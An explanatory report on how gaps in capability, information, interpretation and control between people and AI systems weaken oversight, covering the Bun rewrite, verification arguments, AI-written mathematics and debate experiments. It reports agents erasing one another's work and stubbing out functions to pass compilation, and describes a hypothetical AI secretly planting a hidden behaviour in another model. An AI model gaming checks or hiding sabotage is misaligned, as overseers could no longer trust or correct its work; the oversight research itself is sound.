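# Human–AI asymmetries in capability, information, interpretation and control, and their effect on oversight

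## What oversight requires and where humans and AI systems are unequal

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge an AI system's work and step in when it goes wrong. Regulators rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems in order to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Such rules assume that the overseer can tell good work from bad and act on what she finds. That assumption is weaker when the system is better than she is at the task, has information she lacks, reasons in ways she cannot follow, or acts faster than she can respond. Computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all studied these inequalities, often under different names. Researchers in scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety, look for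 ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors.

### A change of a million lines

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes a case that involves most of these difficulties. He created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and in May 2026 he set AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files over many steps. About 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at a time, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. After 11 days, the change added 1,009,272 lines, and he had to decide whether to accept it. Reading those lines at one a second, without sleep, would take 280 hours, longer than the agents took to write them.

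He read much of the code side by side with the original, but his confidence came mainly from other evidence. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work with instructions to find faults, and an existing test suite ran more than a million checks. He confirmed that the tests were running, tried some commands himself and merged the change. The team later found and fixed 19 regressions (things that had worked before and now did not). One came from a line that looks much the same in both languages. Rust's release builds drop a certain kind of internal check along with any code inside it, and one such check contained a step the program needed. The account's author is an interested party who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

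The difficulty of reviewing agents' work is less exceptional than this scale. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review. These are opinions, and the sample was not meant to be representative, but public records are consistent with them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in popular software repositories, 84% of the changes agents proposed had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, though maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment.

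### Oversight and control

The overseer is the person or group responsible for judging an AI system's work and intervening when it goes wrong. In the Bun case, this was one engineer. Gaube and colleagues call the overseer's two tasks monitoring and intervening, and an overseer who can do only one is of little use.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve the narrower term "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight, as they use the word, is part of management and governance or happens after the event, and it often aims to detect and repair failures. Early in the Bun rewrite, several agents ran commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. The engineer then forbade those commands, and later he capped the memory and processing power that test runs could use. By these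 definitions, both measures were control, while the search for regressions after the merge was oversight.

His approval of the finished change is harder to classify as oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood discuss a production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Someone who treats the line and the inspector as one system will say that it contains a control, while someone who treats them as two will say that the inspector oversees the line. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision with practical consequences, but they insist that in either case oversight can prevent harm only if it has some control to act through. From here on, oversight means the whole job of judging and intervening, and control means the power to constrain, stop or change the system.

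### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a human overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if she meets all of four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives her this. A broken button, or a procedure in which nobody acts on her objections, is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about her situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.

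The third condition, self-control, means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion or tedium can destroy it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles for months without incident may be unable to stay attentive. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that she must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Conflicting roles put this at risk. The engineer who approved the Bun rewrite had also started it, and he worked for the company whose model had written it. He recognised the general problem, at least for the agents, and gave writing and reviewing to separate copies of Claude because whoever writes code tends to want it accepted.

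On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A person who signs off on work she had no means of judging is therefore not morally responsible for the harm she failed to stop, whatever her job description says. The definition sets no fixed measure of "sufficient" knowledge or "fitting" intentions, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing a university admissions tool. Its proponents acknowledge this weakness and defend it. Without a fixed measure, the conditions are better for diagnosing why oversight failed than for certifying in advance that it will succeed. For instance, they cannot settle whether the Bun review was good enough.

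### The four asymmetries

| Asymmetry | Definition | Condition it threatens most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One side can do tasks that the other cannot do, or does them much better | Epistemic access: the overseer lacks the skill to tell whether the work is right |
| Information | One side has observed facts about the situation that the other has not | Epistemic access: the overseer lacks the evidence |
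| Interpretive | One side can make sense of the other's reasoning or states better than the reverse | Epistemic access: the overseer cannot work out why the system did what it did |
| Control | One side can act on, stop or change the other more easily than the reverse | Causal power: the overseer cannot intervene, or cannot do so in time |

Three of the four asymmetries undermine the same condition, which is one reason people conflate them. Self-control and fitting intentions are properties of the overseer, and no asymmetry removes them directly, but working with the system can still weaken them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues from decades of research on automation that overseeing agents degrades the overseer. One familiar form of this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

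In practice, the four asymmetries usually occur together. Simple cases that each isolate one asymmetry as far as possible show that they are distinct.

A chess engine can play far better than its owner even though both have the same board and rules. The engine displays the lines it has calculated, and the owner can switch it off. If it recommends a quiet pawn move, she can confirm that the move is legal but may still have no idea whether it is good. More data about the position would not help her. She needs more skill, or a way to check moves that takes less skill than playing.

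A twenty-line backup script copies files overnight, a job its owner could do by hand. One night the disk fills up and the copying fails, but someone has switched off the error log, so the only message she receives is "finished". The script is less capable than its owner but has information she lacks, and switching the log back on removes the problem. Coding agents produce the same situation at a larger scale. An agent may read a file of passwords or run a command while producing code, and the finished code may show no trace of this. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited agent actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Such overseers work under partial observability, which means they see only part of what happened.

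A person can have all the information about a system's reasoning, and the ability to check each step, and still be unable to interpret the whole. Suppose that a program proves a theorem by splitting it into a hundred thousand sub-cases and settling each with a rule that a student could apply. The program prints every step, so a reader can check any line, but she may still not grasp why the theorem is true. *Grounds for trust* (2019) distinguishes access to the steps of a computation from the ability to survey them. This example shows only half of an interpretive asymmetry, since the program cannot interpret its reader either. A language model trained on vast amounts of human writing may add the other half, because it can often predict how people will reason and respond.

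A person can understand a system fully and still be too slow to control it. For example, the owner of a trading program may have written its rule herself, be able to apply it by hand and receive a complete log. But the program places orders within milliseconds, so if market conditions change and the rule starts to lose money, the losses occur before she has read the first entry. Manheim and Homewood call this general problem a speed mismatch, in which the time to harm is shorter than the time a person needs to understand and react. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that a split-second option to override may give a person no causal power at all. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person "in the loop" exercises no meaningful control if she "arrives after the consequential state change". She cannot always repair the damage afterwards either, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026)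 warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that take irreversible actions. The direction of the asymmetry depends on the timescale, however. The trading program has the advantage over a millisecond, but over a day its owner can rewrite or delete it, and it can do nothing comparable to her.

### Opacity and incomprehensibility

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a person may fail to understand a system's reasoning: opacity, where people lack the tools to read it, and incomprehensibility, where they can read it but cannot follow it. Rost treats opacity as an engineering problem that research may solve, whereas incomprehensibility would persist even with full access.

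One of Rost's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult it in sentencing, provided they were warned about its limits. Outsiders could not inspect the tool because its developer claimed trade-secret protection. Its reasoning was inaccessible, but people could have followed it once they had it, because the tool is a simple statistical model. The example stretches the definition a little, since the obstacle was legal rather than a missing instrument. Reasoning can also be difficult without being incomprehensible. A diligent reader can follow a 200-page judicial opinion because she and the judge think in broadly the same way.

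Philosophers often use "opacity" for both problems. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses work on computer simulations by Paul Humphreys, who applied the term to computations with more relevant steps than a human can follow. That use is closer to what this report calls incomprehensibility. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that a system is opaque only to someone in particular. For example, the developers of a neural network can usually look up the values of its learned parameters, but its users cannot. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even a person competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections to examine.

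*On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines a system as incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain of its decisions. An overseer seldom needs complete understanding, only enough to reduce the risk, so a system could be incomprehensible in this strict sense and still be open to useful oversight. Conversely, an overseer who has an hour cannot follow a trace that would take a month to read, even if anyone could understand it given that time. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case for a superintelligent system because its advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform. This argument concerns a hypothetical system and seems too quick, since an advantage can also come from performing many ordinary steps, as the proof program does.

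### Training on human ratings and reasoning in text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual form, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. Manheim and Homewood class the result as control exercised before deployment, because a model that could have produced a harmful answer may no longer do so. But the ratings reflect what looks right to raters, so if an asymmetry prevents a rater from seeing a fault, training can reward the faulty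 answer.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. Each piece of text a language model produces depends on the pieces before it, so later steps can build on earlier ones, which often improves the final answer. The text may also show an overseer reasoning that would otherwise be hidden, though imperfectly. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) found that how the steps in these texts depend on one another differs substantially from what human readers suppose.

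### Where the advantage lies with the human

The definitions refer to "one side" because each asymmetry can run in either direction, and two can run in opposite directions at once. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this mathematically. The human has private knowledge of her own goals, while the AI system has private information about the quality of the action it proposes. Although the two are on the same team, the model contains a region where avoidable harm occurs. In that region, the system has information showing that the action is harmful and that shutdown would help, but the human trusts her prior expectation and does not check.

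The overseer's most dependable advantage is perhaps knowing the goal. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents, the most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they had requested (51%). In the Bun rewrite, for example, agents told to get every part of the program through the compiler began replacing failing functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did none of the original functions' work. Sumner had a rule added for the reviewing agents, and the practice stopped within hours. Sterz and colleagues also report the hope that people judge unusual cases and social norms better than AI systems do, but they describe the evidence on human oversight in general as mixed.

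Capability also can't be ranked on a single scale, because it is a profile of many skills. One party is more capable overall only if it is at least as good at every skill and better at some, and in most pairings of a person and an AI system, neither meets that condition. The agents that wrote 1,300 lines a minute also erased one another's work. Rost calls a capability asymmetry "radical" once the overseer can no longer evaluate the system independently, and "bounded" before that. If capability is a profile, an overseer may reach that point for one judgement long before she reaches it for another. For example, an engineer may be able to confirm that a million checks ran and passed, but not that no faults lie outside those checks.

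## Checking work one could not have done

The engineer in the Bun case could not have written a million lines of Rust in 11 days, yet he had to decide whether they were good. Much of the hope for overseeing capable AI systems rests on the idea that recognising good work takes less ability than producing it. If so, a capability asymmetry need not prevent the overseer from knowing whether the work is good.

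### The argument and its defenders

The argument that people can oversee systems more capable than themselves rests on the claim that checking work is easier than doing it, and that people can therefore check work they cannot do.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defended the first premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, that shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and that employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. He also cited peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each), yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since two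 committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree and both be wrong.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and a computer can check many attempts within seconds. The check should also track quality closely and let developers rank solutions. If Wei is right, AI systems will gain their largest lead over people on tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks a weaker overseer is best placed to oversee. He notes that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and that these are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks for hard-to-verify tasks rarely become popular,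 so this evidence covers few such tasks.

Wei and Leike both acknowledge that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Leike gives the example of a signature, which is easier for its owner to write than for anyone else to authenticate.

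Even where checking work is easier than doing it, checking may still be too hard for someone who could not have done the work. If designing a bridge takes ten years of training and checking the design takes five, someone with one year of training can do neither. Effective oversight also requires the overseer to check the properties that matter, finish in time and be able to act on what she finds.

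Leike's own plan was more modest than the general conclusion. He wanted AI systems to do alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, and people to discard any results they could not rigorously evaluate. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, he describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. He thinks the problem of aligning systems whose actions people do not understand is unsolved, and he reports little progress during 2025 on hard tasks with fuzzy criteria. He hopes people can build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, whose work they can follow, and leave the harder problem to it.

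### Certificates and the class NP

Computer science gives the first premise an exact form. To factor 8051, someone can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first division that leaves no remainder is by 83, the 23rd prime, and the result is 97. Someone who already has 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm their product in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible.

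The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, some questions have answers that are quick to check but that no method can always find quickly.

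Leike cites this belief to support his premise, but it does so only partly. A question is in NP only if its "yes" answers are easy to check. The belief therefore concerns tasks already chosen for being easy to check, and it does not show how much of the work people want to delegate is like that.

The claim "this program never fails", by contrast, is easier to refute than to confirm. One input that crashes the program refutes it, and anyone can confirm the crash by running the program on that input again, but no single successful run confirms the claim. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A million successful tests would cover roughly one input in 18 trillion. The Bun rewrite passed more than a million checks and still contained at least 19 regressions.

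A proof would establish that the program works on every input, and it can be short even when the list of inputs is very long. For example, we can know that doubling any whole number gives an even number without testing each one. But someone has to find the proof, and a correct program does not always have a short one.

In some cases, checking is provably harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. This limit matters less to an overseer who can refuse work. She can ask for a program that stops for an obvious reason, or for a proof that it stops, and send back anything she cannot follow, though she will also refuse some good work.

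Many practical tasks combine both kinds of claim. One of Wei's examples of an easily verified problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests candidate solutions, has worked on this problem. A computer can easily check that a proposed arrangement fits and beats the previous record, but this check does not show that no smaller hexagon would work. An overseer who only wants an improvement can still accept the arrangement.

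### What makes checking hard

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks most delegated work is much harder to check than the argument assumes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he explains his disagreement with Paul Christiano, whose hopes for AI, as Wentworth understands them, depend on delegating alignment research to it. Wentworth believes that if he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because he does not know what to look for, these faults do not affect what he buys, and manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

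This is an impression, and Wentworth concedes that testing it would be costly. One commenter on the essay reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good ideas behind them. A defender of the argument could also reply that a refrigerator's hidden faults do not show that its owner could more easily build a better one. That reply defends the first premise but not the second, because an overseer's checks may still miss the faults that matter even if she would be worse at doing the work herself.

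People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind, and tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. Some results come with no short proof that a reader could check. One example, from the discussion below Wentworth's essay, is a biology paper that claims a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsy fabrication or misused statistics, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to establish that the result is right. Preparation can make some of these tasks easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark and that a good set of test cases does much the same for code. Someone still has to prepare the key or the tests, and they cover only what that person thought of.

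Work towards a vague goal is hard to check even when information is plentiful. Another example from the same discussion is a buyer who wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values. She could not write down a test for this, and if an AI system gave her a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, she could not tell whether the proof's assumptions described her values correctly. Software has a milder version of the problem, because stating exactly what a program should do, in a language that a proof tool accepts, can take as much work as writing the program. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that a website works is true of its pages and buttons but not of how safely it stores passwords. Still, people often recognise a violation of a goal that they could not have stated in full, as when developers interrupt a coding agent because it has misunderstood them.

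Results can also arrive too late, or without showing who was at fault. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a minute to propose and years to test. The discussion of Wentworth's essay describes 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that will launch only once. If the launch fails, the worker who built one connector cannot tell whether she did her job correctly, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project.

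The last difficulty is that flaws can lie where nobody looks. One overlooked place is enough for someone to hide a flaw, so a reviewer has to check everywhere. Leike acknowledges that outputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He describes an AI system that writes code for training another model and secretly manipulates the source of random numbers, which is enough to plant a hidden behaviour in that model. A reviewer who does not know that this is possible will approve the code. A reviewer who suspects that the code is malicious cannot safely run it to test it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it herself could then be easier than finding the flaw.

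An overseer's approval becomes less reliable as wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose that a system produces 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that the overseer accepts all the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones (her false positive rate). She accepts 82 answers, of which 2 (2.4%) are wrong. If the wrong answers become more convincing and she accepts half of them, she accepts 90 answers, of which 10 (11%) are wrong, although the system makes no more mistakes than before. This can happen without deception, because training on human ratings can also favour wrong answers that look right. An overseer's error rate on ordinary outputs may therefore not predict her error rate on outputs selected for getting past her.

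Flaws of this kind are usually much easier to confirm once someone has pointed them out. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* makes this point about software bugs. Methods such as debate and critique depend on flaws being easier to confirm in this way. But confirming one reported bug does not show that there are no others.

### Judging and improving

If judging work were separate from doing it, a judge's accuracy would depend little on whether she could have done the work herself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested something close to this on language models. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and used another model to plant errors in them. In one example, a command to delete a database's inactive users became a command to delete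 all its users. Models then tried to improve the faulty answers, either unaided or with feedback that explained how to fix the error.

The main test used pairs of answers, one with the error and one without. The pairs came from cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had repaired the error with feedback but failed without it. A larger model, Gemini-3-Flash, then judged which answer in each pair was better. It preferred the correct answer 87.7% of the time on requests where it could repair the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time on requests where it could repair the error only with feedback.

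This gap of 15.5 percentage points suggests that the abilities to judge and to improve go together. It does not show that one depends on the other, because some errors may be harder to notice in both tasks. Even in the cases it could not repair alone, the judge chose correctly nearly three-quarters of the time, which is fairly high given that declaring a tie counted as a mistake.

When judges compared an original answer with the same answer containing a planted error, they preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. They did worse when a model had rewritten both answers. In cases where Gemini-3-Flash had repaired the error only with feedback, it recognised the better of its own two answers 54.4% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a stronger model, scored 54.6%. The pairs with a planted error differed in little else, whereas rewritten answers differ in many ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues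 found that their judges favoured changes of style over corrections of substance.

The link between being able to write an answer and being able to judge one may be weaker in people than in language models. A model uses the same stored knowledge for both, whereas a person's two abilities can come from different experience. For example, a food critic who cannot cook has still eaten many meals. People can also run a program, look something up or ask a specialist, and they sometimes know things that a model does not. In real conversations, Gemini-3-Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases unaided and in 89% when it had the user's feedback, though the automated scoring behind these figures agreed only weakly with human annotators.

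The researchers also tried having people compare the pairs of answers, but this was too difficult to do at scale because the answers were long and the topics required expertise in too many fields. The human version of the question remains untested, but this experience is some evidence against the view that people can easily judge such work.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should suit the argument well, because people can check a proof that they could not have found themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 families of related results, and some claim progress on famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. An independent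 group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal notation, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The keyword "sorry" lets the writer leave a gap in a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) noted that none of the proofs contained "sorry".

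Such a check determines whether the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms (starting assumptions) that the proof uses, however long or ingenious the proof is. The person relying on the check does not need to follow the argument, so the capability asymmetry hardly matters for this question. A reviewer who would have needed months to read a proof can concentrate on the theorem's statement, its definitions and its axioms.

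But she does have to read those. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a formal version mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number. It would be easy to prove, since every even number is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof because it cannot check the definition against what mathematicians mean by "prime", and Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

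The proof checker Lean also does not check whether a result is new. In 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected the claim. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Lean could have accepted formal proofs of these results even though they were already published.

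Formal proofs also take work to produce. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution OpenAI claimed in September 2026, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. About 42% of the main October results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on experts reading the argument. In February, when it published an earlier set of AI proofs, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

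Problems appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. Lean rejects faulty steps of that kind, so a faithful formalisation would have exposed the error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some for problems with the proofs or exact statements and others for problems with citations. Accounts differ on who noticed the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only problems found early, and the true error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious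 ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Reviewers disagreed about how readable the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians' work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Although the proof may still be correct, his reaction shows that a specialist may be unable to check a manuscript in his own area by reading it, and that even a correct proof may teach other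 mathematicians very little.

### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go have been stronger than any human for years, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won a game. Leike mentions, in his caveat about outputs built to deceive, that superhuman Go programs "have simple exploits".

The best-known exploit is against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Amateurs could defeat this second program, but it won almost all its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help during play.

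A weaker player can therefore expose a serious fault in a stronger one, and everyone can verify it from the final position. But years of excellent play had not revealed the fault, because KataGo could face far more positions than anyone could test. People learned where to look from another program, which needed a great deal of computation to find the fault. Researchers tried several defences, including further training against the attack and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but by 2024 newly trained opponents had beaten every defence tested. People could confirm each new defeat from the final board, but had no comparable way to confirm that a repaired program was safe from the next attack.

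## Helping a weaker judge with debate, critique and stepwise oversight

People learned of KataGo's weakness from another program, and several proposals for overseeing capable AI systems try to make such help routine. Overseers who cannot find the flaws in a piece of work have other AI systems point them out, or have systems they already trust evaluate stronger ones. Researchers usually call the overseer the judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model.

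### How the methods would narrow the gap

Critique is the simplest method. A model reports the faults in a piece of work, and the judge checks them instead of searching for faults herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code written by models, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. It also cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise. Critique can therefore keep up with more capable systems only if the critics improve at least as much as the work becomes harder to criticise.

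Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the one that convinces the judge wins, so each has an incentive to object to the other's claims. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one.

An invented example shows why this could be true. Two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to look at only one invoice. Each debater gives a subtotal for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge tells them to repeat the process with that half. After ten rounds they disagree about the amount of a single invoice, and the judge looks it up. She only has to add pairs of subtotals, never the whole list. If the dishonest debater's subtotals add up to a false total, at least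 one of them must also be false, so the honest debater can lead the judge to the error.

The example works because a sum breaks into small parts that the judge can check and the honest debater can calculate. Many real arguments don't break up so neatly. Theorists have tried to extend the result, and Elasky and colleagues describe two of these attempts. In one, from 2023, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more computing power. The other, from 2025, is meant to limit arguments that sound convincing but that a judge struggles to evaluate. These are mathematical results about idealised judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that Irving and his co-authors left open whether people would judge debates well enough.

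In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels many examples, with some mistakes, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. The supervisor gets no help judging individual answers. Collin Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that the stronger model is sometimes more accurate than the labels. One explanation is that it already has most of the ability it needs and mainly learns from the labels which task people want done. The method should cope better with random mistakes than with consistent ones. If the supervisor mislabels one example in ten at random, no simple rule predicts the mistakes, so the model may learn the rule behind the other nine. But if the supervisor approves every answer that sounds confident, the model can learn to sound confident.

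In nested oversight, a trusted system supervises one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, people treat the stronger system as trusted and let it supervise the next, so no overseer has to supervise a system much stronger than itself. Each step can use debate, critique or some other method.

### Early tests and the hidden text

Early experiments on debate mostly used questions about a long passage and gave the judge less information than the debaters had. In 2022, short debates written by people failed to improve judges' accuracy. In studies from 2023 and 2024, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read, and debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Consultancy has since become the usual baseline because it resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where the rater sees arguments only from the system she is rating.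 A larger study in 2024 also tested debate without a hidden text and found that it did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence for her rather than from better checking. Jiang and colleagues object that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability, because a judge who has every relevant document can still fall for a lie too sophisticated for her to follow.

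The earlier experiments still apply to some real overseers. For example, a debater who quotes an agent's log would help someone who reads only the agent's final report. But the experiments provide little evidence about judges who can see everything and still cannot tell whether the work is right. The main studies from 2026 therefore use judges who can see all the text but are less capable or less knowledgeable than the debaters.

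### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for five experiments. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one about little-known developments in science and technology, read a debate and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

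In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it (p = .028, corrected for multiple comparisons). In the consultancy group, where one adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The p-value makes the gain from debate look more certain than it is. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The group also started unusually low, while the other four started at between 50% and 52%, which is what guessing would produce. If people were partly guessing, a group that started low by bad luck would tend to improve somewhat on a second attempt, whatever it had read in between.

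Two of those other groups also read debates before a discussion. Their accuracy rose from 51.97% to 62.99% and from 50.48% to 54.29%, though neither rise was statistically significant after correction. All three groups improved, so debate probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. In one experiment, participants read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another within the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after it, and the final figure did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0). The evidence for the claim is that this group and the main group finished with almost the same accuracy. But the confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is wide enough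 to be compatible with no transfer, so the study does not establish that the benefit carries over.

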